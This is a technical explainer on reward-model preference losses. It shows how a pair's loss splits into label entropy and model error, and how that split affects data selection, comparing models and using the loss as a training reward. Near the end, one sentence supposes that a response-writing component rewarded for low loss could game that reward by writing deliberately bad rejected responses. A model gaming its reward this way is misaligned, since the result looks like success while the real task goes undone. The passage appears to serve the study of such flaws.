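# Separating pair difficulty from reward-model quality in preference-learning losses

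## Preference pairs, reward models and the uses of the loss

Preference learning is a way of training language models from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answer people will prefer. The method suits tasks such as summarizing or giving advice, where nobody can write down the correct answer in advance but most readers can pick the better of two attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step pipeline in which developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

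The reward model learns by lowering its preference loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person made. Every training run computes this loss for every pair, so engineers have found other uses for it, usually as a measurement. But the loss depends on both how good the reward model is and how hard the pair is, and most of these uses need to measure only one of them.

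### How people make a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response the labeller preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which developers sample two responses to each prompt from an instruction-tuned language model and record which one human labellers prefer. Developers also take labels from other language models or from programs that check answers.

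The two responses also don't have to come from the same model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked trained labellers to choose the better of two summaries, almost always of a Reddit post, and released the results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reanalyses 92,842 of these comparisons, all from the training part of the release, and sorts the pairs by the origin of their summaries. Some pairs compare two samples from one model, while others compare two versions of a model, two sizes from one family, or two different families. Some include one or two summaries written by people.

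A pair's origin matters because it affects how much the two responses differ. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labellers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labellers on the most difficult comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient labellers on the easiest. The most difficult comparisons were between two responses sampled from a single model at high temperature.

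Later evidence suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the pairs themselves rather than from careless labellers. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, used 16 annotators who had each labelled at least nine out of ten easily distinguishable pairs correctly. They saw an instruction and two model responses in random order, and each pair received four labels. The annotators still agreed with one another only about 67 percent of the time.

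A preference dataset needs some hard pairs if the reward model is to learn fine distinctions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal but nothing subtle about truthfulness. But if the two responses are too similar, labels become noisy and expensive.

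### From scores to a probability

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score. In the common design that Lambert describes, the model is an ordinary language model with an added linear layer that turns the internal state at the last token of the response into the score. The design is still used at large scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, reports adding a linear predictor to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model and training the resulting reward model for one pass over human preference pairs.

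Two scores do not yet make a prediction about which response a person will choose. For that, nearly everyone uses a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Strengths have to be positive and a neural network's output can be any number, so one writes each strength as $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the score. With $s_c$ for the chosen response and $s_r$ for the rejected one,

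$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_c-s_r)}} = \sigma(s_c-s_r).$$

The middle step divides top and bottom by $e^{s_c}$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result depends only on the score gap $g = s_c - s_r$. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so we can't tell from a score of 5 alone whether a response is good.

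The formula is more a convenience than a theory of human judgement. As Zhao notes, real labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions, the raters' expertise and disagreement about values, and the Bradley–Terry model reduces all of this to a single gap in scores. It still gives a simple probability for each label, which is enough to train on.

### The preference loss

Training looks for the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of $\sigma(g)$ over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Each pair then contributes its own term, the preference loss:

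$$L = -\ln \sigma(g) = \ln\left(1+e^{-g}\right).$$

Three gaps are enough to show how it behaves.

| Score gap | Probability given to the recorded preference | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |

The loss in the middle row, 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), is that of a model that cannot separate the two responses at all. In the outer rows, one confident miss adds about as much loss as seventeen equally confident hits. The losses in these two rows differ by exactly 2 because swapping the label on a pair with gap $g$ always adds exactly $g$ to the loss. A wrong label on a pair that the model scores correctly and confidently therefore produces a large loss, although nothing is wrong with the model.

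The same loss can train a language model directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues call this direct preference optimization, or DPO. It involves two language models: the policy $\pi$, which is the one in training, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is normally the policy's own starting point. The score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\beta \ln\left(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$, which measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method ties the policy to the reference. With $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

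$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowered that of the rejected response by 5. The gap is then 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the loss is 0.371. If the policy starts identical to the reference policy, every gap is zero at the first step and every pair, easy or hard, has a loss of 0.693, so differences between pairs appear only as training proceeds.

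### Other jobs for the loss

The loss exists for gradient descent, in which the training program computes how the loss would change with each model parameter and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The uses described below are additional.

Developers can also use the loss to choose data. A developer with more pairs than they can train on might keep those with the highest loss, because the model may have the most to learn from them. A developer who worries about wrong labels might discard those same pairs. Both policies are reasonable, though they use the loss in opposite ways. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO performed significantly worse on a public dataset of dialogue preferences when they corrupted 20 percent of the labels. But discarding doubtful pairs can also remove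 useful data. Stiennon and colleagues, who filtered by label confidence and not by loss, found that low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than high-confidence ones but were still better to include than to leave out. A milder option is weighting, which keeps every pair but counts it for more or less according to its loss.

Developers can also use the loss to order the data in a curriculum, which presents easy examples before hard ones. This requires an estimate of difficulty, and the loss is the one that takes the least compute. Huang and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss relative to that of other pairs. They followed 16 pairs from the start of training to step 30,000 and found that a pair's difficulty varied with the state of the model, so an order fixed at the start can become outdated.

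A third use of the loss is comparing reward models. The natural method is to average each model's loss over held-out pairs, which neither model saw in training, and prefer the model with the lower average. Zhao recommends judging reward models by held-out accuracy (how often the chosen response gets the higher score), by calibration (whether choices the model gives an 80 percent probability occur 80 percent of the time) and by downstream behaviour. The loss depends on both accuracy and calibration. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged, but it widens the gap on a misranked pair from −2 to −4, for example, which raises that pair's loss from 2.127 to 4.018. The comparison is fair when both models are evaluated on the same pairs, but not when the pairs differ, because the model with the easier pairs will tend to have the lower average even if it is no better.

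The last use of the loss, the most recent and probably the most delicate, is as a training reward for some other component. In reinforcement learning, each output a component produces receives a number, the training reward, and outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Huang and colleagues train a scheduler, which picks the pairs for each training step, on a reward that depends partly on how far the average DPO loss falls. Rubric writers, models that draw up the criteria for judging an answer, are trained on a coarser measure related to the loss. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a rubric receives 1 if a judge that uses it recovers the recorded preference and 0 if not. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rubric receives a higher reward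 when it favours the preferred response.

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the preference loss, with its sign reversed, directly as a training reward. Because people want different things, a single reward model for everyone will be wrong about some of them. In this system, one language model reads what is known about a user, such as past conversations, and writes a short summary of that user's preferences. A reward model then scores responses with the summary as an additional input. Nam, Wan and colleagues argue that a good summary lets the reward model predict the user's choices, so they set the reward for the summary to $\ln \sigma(g)$. A summary that leads to a gap $g$ of 2 gets a reward of −0.127, and one that leaves the gap at 0 gets −0.693. Training alternates between the two models,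 with one fixed while the other learns.

One of Nam and colleagues' datasets, in which half of the users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats, shows why this can work. Without information about the user, a reward model can do no better than a probability of 0.5 on a dog-against-cat pair, which gives a loss of 0.693. A summary that mentions the user's preferred animal can bring the loss close to zero, so here the training reward reflects the quality of the summary. Across their benchmarks, they report gains of 11 to 77 percent in reward-model accuracy over the standard Bradley–Terry model. But when a user is nearly indifferent between two responses, even a perfect summary gets a reward close to −0.693, which can be lower than the reward for a vague summary on an easier pair.

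### One loss, two causes

Even a perfect reward model can have an average loss of about 0.67 on a close pair. If 60 out of 100 people would choose response A and 40 would choose response B, a perfect model gives A a probability of 0.6. Its loss is 0.511 when the label is A and 0.916 when the label is B. Over many labels, the average is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673, which is the lowest average any model can achieve on this pair.

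An easy pair can produce the same loss if the reward model is poor. If everybody prefers A but the model gives A a probability of only 0.51, the label is always A and the loss is −ln 0.51, which is again 0.673. A better model could reduce it almost to zero. All of this loss is therefore model error, whereas all of the loss in the first example is irreducible, meaning that it remains even for a model that predicts the true preference probability.

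A program that selects pairs by their loss treats these two alike, though further training can improve the model on only one of them. A summary writer whose training reward is the negative loss receives −0.67 on average in both cases, even though nobody could improve one summary and the other may have given the reward model almost no information. In practice the problem is usually worse than the averages suggest, because many pairs have only one label. The developer then sees a loss of either 0.511 or 0.916 on the close pair, depending on whom the labelling firm asked.

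## Working out how much of a loss comes from the pair and how much from the model

The split between irreducible loss and model error is exact, and it holds for any pair and any reward model. Let $p^*$ be the true preference probability, which is the chance that a label favours the first of the two responses, and let $q$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the same outcome. A label for the first response costs the model $-\ln q$, and a label for the second costs $-\ln(1-q)$. Weighting each cost by how often it occurs gives the expected loss:

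$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -p^*\ln q-(1-p^*)\ln(1-q).$$

To separate the pair from the model, subtract $p^*\ln p^*+(1-p^*)\ln(1-p^*)$, add it back, and collect the terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \underbrace{-p^*\ln p^*-(1-p^*)\ln(1-p^*)}_{H(p^*)}\;+\;\underbrace{p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{q}+(1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-q}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q)}.$$

The first part, $H(p^*)$, is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable the label is. It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when people split evenly. This part is the irreducible loss, because it does not depend on the model's prediction $q$.

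The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p^*$ to $q$, and it equals the model error. It is the average extra loss that comes from predicting $q$ when the truth is $p^*$. It can't be negative. Since $\ln z \le z-1$ for every positive $z$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q) = p^*\ln\frac{q}{p^*}+(1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p^*} \le (q-p^*)+(p^*-q) = 0,$$

and the two sides are equal only when $q=p^*$. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the same identity for a choice among any number of options.

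### Two models and two pairs

For example, 95 percent of labels might favour the first response in an easy pair, compared with 60 percent in the earlier close pair. Model A predicts both probabilities correctly. Model B is underconfident and predicts 0.80 and 0.50.

| Model | Pair | $p^*$ | $q$ | Expected loss | Irreducible loss | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
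| A | Close | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| B | Easy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.292 | 0.199 | 0.094 |
| B | Close | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The model error in the third row, for example, is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) = 0.163 − 0.069 = 0.094. An engineer who saw only B's loss on the easy pair (0.292) and A's loss on the close pair (0.673) would conclude that B is much better than A, although only B is in error. The raw loss is also a poor guide to where B is weakest. B's loss is higher on the close pair, but its model error is almost five times as large on the easy pair.

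A small model error can still matter. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* also shows that a model whose expected loss exceeds the irreducible loss by $\varepsilon$ can be at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ less accurate than a perfect model. On the close pair, B's error of 0.020 allows accuracy to fall by up to 0.20. B scores the two responses equally there, so if an arbitrary tie-break picks the less popular one, accuracy drops from 0.60 to 0.40, almost exactly the limit. The bound is looser on the easy pair, where B's error of 0.094 doesn't reduce accuracy because its predicted probability of 0.80 still ranks the more popular response first.

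Researchers can separate the two parts of a loss when they know the entropy of the labels. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the labels compare short clips of video-game play, and an annotator who sees no difference can record indifference, which counts as half a vote for each clip. No model can get below 0.693 on such a label, so the share of indifferent labels sets a minimum for the average loss. This minimum is high in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and many clips contain none. The loss was fairly close to the minimum in both games, but 50 to 100 percent above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest. A ranking of these reward models by raw loss would therefore partly reflect how often a player scores in each game.

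When the irreducible part of the loss is large, real improvements in a model can look trivial. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) predicted overall hotel ratings on Tripadvisor from ratings of particular aspects, using squared error rather than a preference loss. Their method cut the reducible part of the error by up to 69 percent compared with linear regression, but they describe the benefit as modest next to the noise in the data. The close pair is a more extreme case, because replacing B with A removes all of the model error but lowers the expected loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, or about 3 percent.

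How much of the loss is irreducible also depends on what information the model receives. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) defines a pooled preference probability as the average of the individual annotators' probabilities. A pooled value of 0.60 could mean that every annotator is unsure, or that 60 percent of them always choose the first response and 40 percent always choose the second. For a model that receives only the pair, the entropy is 0.673 in both cases. But in the second case, a model that also receives the annotator's identity could bring the loss close to zero, as happened with the dog and cat lovers in Nam and colleagues' dataset. For a personalised system, $p^*$ should therefore be the probability for the particular user.

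### One recorded label in place of an average

The formula describes an average over many labels, but most preference pairs have only one. On the easy pair, model A's loss is 0.051 if the labeller chose the first response and 2.996 if the labeller chose the second, so a single label never gives the average of 0.199. If the labeller chose the second by mistake, a perfect model has a loss of 3.0, more than ten times model B's average loss on the same pair.

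Better models have a higher loss on wrongly labelled pairs. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from noisy comparisons of an agent's behaviour, proves that if a model's loss on correctly labelled pairs is at most $\rho$, its loss on a wrongly labelled pair is at least about $-\ln\rho+\rho/2$. This bound is 3.0, the loss in the example, when $\rho=0.051$, and 4.6 when $\rho=0.01$. Each halving of $\rho$ raises the bound by about 0.69.

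Wrong labels are common enough to matter. The Atari researchers observed mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their human labels. They trained the reward model assuming that an annotator answers at random 10 percent of the time, replacing each predicted probability $q$ with $0.9q+0.05$. This keeps every probability at or above 0.05, so the loss on a single label can't exceed 3.0.

Estimates for text are higher but harder to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a program for finding label errors, to HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of dialogues. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 labels, or 39 percent, as potentially noisy. Cleanlab works from a trained model's predictions, so many of these may be close pairs where the labeller held the less common view. According to the paper, complex or ambiguous prompts produce more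 disagreement, which makes it even harder to tell errors from close pairs.

In some cases, reading the pair is enough to tell where the loss comes from. *RE-PO* (2025), which introduces a training method that estimates how likely each label is to be correct, describes a prompt that asked for a topic as a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response marked as preferred began with the right number, 13, but continued with a long series of extra problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The method estimated a 3.7 percent chance that the label was correct.

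### Pairs that are clear to people but slow for a model

The formula also counts some difficulty as model error. If everyone agrees about a pair, its entropy is zero, so all of its loss is model error by definition. But some distinctions that are obvious to people are slow or impossible for a given kind of model to learn. A high model error on such a pair doesn't mean that this model is worse than others of its kind.

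In the Atari experiments, for example, the loss on the racing game Enduro was more than four times the floor set by the label entropy. Points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by one point, and the simulated annotator always preferred the higher-scoring one. The reward model never learned these tiny differences, but it did learn the events that mattered, such as crashes, and an agent trained on its scores played the game well.

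Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found something similar in language models trained with DPO. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which the score gap stayed above 0.4. Across four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained ten times on different samples of the training data, the pairs reached this point in much the same order. Something about the pairs must be responsible, but we can't tell from the order alone whether it is ambiguity, wrong labels or subtlety.

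Gao and colleagues ran two further experiments that narrow this down. In the first, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs, which should have helped if most of those labels were wrong, but performance did not recover. This rules out widespread mislabelling but not close pairs, because when people are evenly split, reversing the labels makes no difference on average. The second experiment, which compared model sizes, is more informative. Training on the easiest 64 percent of pairs worked best for a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with the easiest 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one. A large model can learn no more than a small one from a pair on which people split evenly, so at least some of the hard pairs must contain distinctions that only the larger model could use. The percentages are rough, since each is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs.

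Dong and colleagues divide the model error into two KL terms, which makes the limit of a model class precise. The first term measures what the model's internal representation discards. If the representation treats two responses as identical, they must get the same score and the model must predict 0.5, whatever people prefer. The second term measures disagreement that no single scale of scores can express. Suppose that two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best set of scores makes all three equal. The expected loss on each pair is then 0.693 and the entropy is 0.637, which leaves a model error of 0.057 that training cannot remove.

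A richer representation reduces the first term but can increase the second, because it exposes more of these cycles. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error with a representation of intermediate size. Model error also includes whatever the chosen type of model cannot learn or has not yet had time to learn, so splitting the loss into entropy and KL divergence does not quite separate pair difficulty from model quality.

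### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Whether difficulty does any harm depends on what the loss is for. It does least when two models face the same pairs, because the entropy is then the same for both and cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_B]-\mathbb{E}[L_A] = \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q_B)-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q_A).$$

A's average loss over the easy and close pairs is 0.436, and B's is 0.493. The difference of 0.057 is the average of B's two model errors, and we can compute it without knowing the entropy.

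*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two theories of how people choose between pairs of short paths through a grid world. A theory based on the total reward along each path had a loss of 0.62. A theory based on regret, which measures how far a path departs from the best available decisions, had a loss of 0.57. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The 0.05 difference between the two theories is a difference in model error, however inconsistent the participants were. But we can't tell from these losses how much room for improvement remains, since the entropy of the choices could be 0.55 or 0.30.

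Using single labels adds noise to the comparison but does not bias it toward either model. On the easy pair, A's loss is 0.172 lower than B's when the label is the usual one and 1.386 higher when it is not. A's advantage averages 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.34 across labels. An evaluator would need about 52 labels on pairs like this one to reduce the standard error to half that average.

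Labelling mistakes are more serious because they change the probability that the models have to match. If 5 percent of labels on the easy pair are accidentally reversed, the first response wins only 90.5 percent of the time, and A still has the lower loss, 0.331 against 0.355. At 10 percent, the first response wins 86 percent of the time, and B has the lower loss, 0.417 against 0.464. B also has the lower average loss across the two pairs if both have 10 percent of their labels reversed. The entropy still cancels, but it is now the entropy of the faulty labels, which B predicts better because it is less confident. Both error rates are within the range that the Atari researchers observed.

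### Acting on a pair that someone else has chosen

Difficulty matters in a different way when the loss becomes a training reward. Consider a component that receives a pair and produces an output for it, such as Nam and colleagues' summary writer. Write $x$ for the pair and the information about the user, $a$ for the output, $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ for the probability of that output under the component's parameters $\theta$, and $R(x,a)$ for the training reward. The component learns by following the gradient of its expected reward, which is

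$$\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)R(x,a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,R(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

The step uses the fact that $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\ln\pi$. In practice the training program samples a few outputs and averages $R\,\nabla\ln\pi$ over them.

Now subtract from the reward a number $b(x)$ that may depend on the pair but not on the output. Researchers call such a number a baseline. It changes the expected gradient by minus the following amount:

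$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid x) = b(x)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has zero gradient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a baseline should change only how noisy the gradient estimate is, not what the agent is optimizing.

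When the training reward is the negative expected loss, it equals $-H(p^*)-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q)$, where $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the user's preferences and the KL term is the model error. The summary affects $q$ but not $p^*$, so $-H(p^*)$ is a baseline, and the summary writer learns, on average, exactly as if its reward were the negative model error. The entropy term adds noise, which averages out with more samples.

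The same holds with one recorded label, because *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that a baseline may be random as long as it is independent of the output once the prompt is fixed. The user chose before the writer wrote anything, so the label's randomness meets this condition. But the result holds only on average. If the one label on an easy pair is wrong, a summary that leads to a probability of 0.95 for the better response gets −3.0, while a vaguer one that leads to 0.80 gets −1.6. Training on that pair then favours the vaguer summary.

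Noise can increase the number of samples that training needs. Suppose the writer produces either a good summary, which leads the reward model to model A's predictions, or a vague one, which leads it to model B's. The writer's probability of producing the good one is $\sigma(\theta)$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, so $\nabla\ln\pi$ is 0.5 for the good summary and −0.5 for the vague one. On the close pair, with expected losses as rewards, a good summary produces an update of 0.5 × (−0.673) = −0.337, which makes good summaries less likely. A vague one produces +0.347. The average update is +0.005, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation is 68 times as large. The program would need around 4,600 samples for the standard error to fall to the size of the average. If it first subtracts the average reward on this pair, −0.683, both summaries give an update of +0.005 and the noise disappears.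 Real systems can estimate that average reward from a group of outputs for the same pair.

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) measures how much this kind of noise can matter. The agent in the study sends incoming jobs to one of two servers and gets a higher reward when fewer jobs are waiting. A burst of large jobs produces a bad result even after a good decision, much as a close pair produces a high loss even after a good summary. The researchers proved that a baseline may depend on the whole sequence of arrivals, including later ones that the agent couldn't have foreseen, because the agent's choices don't affect them. Their baseline reduced gradient variance by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33 percent, compared with a standard baseline that ignored the arrivals. With the standard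 baseline, the agent struggled to learn even the simple rule of choosing the shorter queue.

Han and Hu also identify a case where the proof fails. Large training systems often generate outputs with one program and update the policy with another, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities. To correct for the difference, engineers multiply each term by the ratio of the second program's probability to the first's, and they often cap that ratio to keep the updates stable. Once they cap it, the terms multiplied by $b(x)$ no longer sum to zero, and a constant added to the reward can change what the component learns.

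The close pair shows the danger. Say the generating program writes the good summary 60 percent of the time, the policy in training gives each summary a probability of 0.5, and the cap is 1.2. (The mismatch is large to keep the numbers readable.) The ratio is 0.83 for the good summary and 1.25 for the vague one, which the cap lowers to 1.2. The expected update is now

$$0.6\times0.833\times0.5\times(-0.673)+0.4\times1.2\times(-0.5)\times(-0.693) = -0.168+0.166 = -0.002,$$

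so training favours the vague summary. On the easy pair, the same calculation gives +0.021, which is in the right direction. Difficulty has become a source of error and not only of noise. Subtracting the average reward first restores an update of +0.005 on the close pair. Han and Hu show that subtracting a group average is enough when engineers cap one ratio for the whole output, but generally leaves a bias when they cap the ratio of each token separately.

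### Choosing the pair

For a scheduler, the action $a$ is the choice of pair, so the entropy depends on the action. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains why this breaks the proof: a term that depends on the action cannot move outside the sum over actions. What remains is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,H(a)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)H(a),$$

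the gradient of the average entropy of the chosen pairs. A scheduler whose reward is the negative loss therefore learns to lower that entropy, and one whose reward is the loss itself learns to raise it. This is bias. More samples don't remove it, and only make the scheduler more certain of the wrong lesson.

Model A has no error on either pair and nothing to gain from training on them, so an ideal scheduler would favor neither, and any preference is bias. A reward for low loss makes the scheduler favor the easy pair (0.199 against 0.673), and a reward for high loss makes it favor the close one. Subtracting the average loss over the two pairs, 0.436, doesn't remove the bias, because the easy pair is then 0.237 below average and the close pair 0.237 above, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

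With model B, a scheduler rewarded for high loss again picks the close pair (loss 0.693, against 0.292 for the easy pair), although B's model error is much larger on the easy pair. A scheduler rewarded for low loss picks the easy pair, which happens to be the right choice at first. But as B improves on that pair, the loss falls towards 0.199, so the scheduler favours the pair more as training on it stops being useful.

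A scheduler rewarded for high loss favours mislabelled easy pairs even more strongly, because model A's loss on such a pair is 3.0, more than four times its expected loss on the close pair. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) tested the effect in image classification. After the researchers gave 10 percent of the training images random labels, the images with the highest loss were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones in all three datasets. Training on the highest-loss images in each batch did far worse than training on randomly chosen ones. The full version of the paper, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), adds that ambiguous images cause the same problem, and its remedy is to subtract a second model's loss.

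Preference data give weaker support for the same conclusion. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) split HH-RLHF into a low-loss half and a high-loss half, and reward models generalised better after training on the low-loss half. The paper interprets this as a sign of noisy labels in the high-loss half, but close pairs, or pairs too subtle for the model, would produce the same result.

Low loss isn't necessarily the better thing to reward, because a scheduler rewarded for it would avoid difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also found that DPO did better on pairs with a large score gap and learned slowly from those with a small one. But it argues that the difficult pairs still carry useful information, and cites earlier work in which removing them made models worse on tests of truthfulness.

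The bias also affects a component that writes one of the two responses, since its output changes the pair. If such a component were rewarded for low preference loss, it could get the reward by writing a rejected response so bad that any reward model would rank the pair correctly.

*AERO* (2026), a system that chooses new pairs while a language model is training, discards every pair whose estimated ambiguity is above a fixed threshold before it selects any for labelling. It sends some prompts to a reliable but expensive labeller and uses a group of reward models to label the rest. For the expensive labeller, it selects the remaining pairs on which the reward models disagree most, because those labels should be the most informative. For the reward models, it selects the remaining pair on which the group is most confident, so these labels still come mostly from easy pairs.

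## Measuring how hard a pair is

Correcting a loss for pair difficulty requires an estimate of difficulty that does not depend on the model being evaluated. Several such estimates exist, but they measure different things. Some measure only how evenly people split over which response is better, which determines the irreducible loss. Others are also affected by wrong labels, or by distinctions that a certain kind of model learns slowly. Developers use these estimates to choose which pairs to train on, and published experiments have reached opposite conclusions about whether to keep the easy pairs or the hard ones.

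### Asking people

The most direct method is to collect several labels for each pair and see how often they disagree. This needs no model, but it needs many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating a pair's preference probability to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes 97 labels when people split evenly and 35 when nine out of ten agree. With only four labels, as in HREF, a close pair on which 60 percent of people prefer the first response looks unanimous 16 percent of the time (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), and an easy pair on which 95 percent agree looks contested 19 percent of the time.

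Disagreement also mixes in careless labelling and differences in taste, and it misses pairs that are clear to people but hard for a model.

The strength of a preference can also be used to measure difficulty. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization data, labellers recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trains reward models on labels from a language model, treated these scores as the true measure of difficulty. Both a 70-billion-parameter language model and a much smaller reward model chose the human-preferred summary less often when people were less confident. Stated confidence therefore partly reflects difficulty for models too, although labellers may use the scale differently.

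ResponseRank (2025) learns preference strength from signals such as response time and agreement between annotators. A slow answer may mean that the pair is close, the text is long or the reader is slow, so the method compares these signals only within groups of similar comparisons.

### Score gaps from a reward model

A strong reward model can estimate difficulty for every pair in a dataset with little effort. If its scores matched human choices exactly, the score gap would give the preference probability, and so the irreducible loss. The gap would be 2.94 on the easy pair and 0.41 on the close one. Real reward models only approximate human choices. *Curriculum-RLAIF* compared the gaps from a 70-billion-parameter reward model with the human confidence scores and found a clear positive relationship. But a gap can also be small because the reward model missed a difference that people see, or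 large because it scored the wrong response much higher.

Lin, Lu and colleagues checked their own gaps against GPT-4, which judged 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half, and it agreed with the human label 83 percent of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40 percent and agreed with the human label less than half the time. So the gap does track consistency, but it tracks the reliability of the labels at least as much. (Twelve verdicts from one model are also not the same as twelve people.)

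A difficulty measure can use either the signed gap or the absolute gap, and the difference is easy to overlook. The preference loss uses the signed gap, which is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label, while the absolute gap ignores the label.

| Signed gap | Preference loss | Difficulty by signed gap | Difficulty by absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | Lowest | Low |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | Medium | High |
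| −0.3 | 0.854 | High | High |
| −4 | 4.018 | Highest | Low |

The pair in the last row is the kind most likely to be mislabeled. A developer who discards difficult pairs would remove it when using the signed measure but keep it when using the absolute one.

Developers can also build pairs of known difficulty. *Curriculum-RLAIF* makes an easy pair by prompting a language model for a deliberately good answer and a deliberately bad one, and a hard pair from two ordinary samples. A pair of intermediate difficulty combines an ordinary sample with a deliberately good or bad answer. This avoids scoring every pair but depends on how well the model follows the instruction. GPT-4o disagreed with the intended order in 11 to 15 percent of the intermediate pairs from a 2-billion-parameter model and 1 to 3 percent of those from a 32-billion-parameter model.

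### Gaps and losses from DPO models

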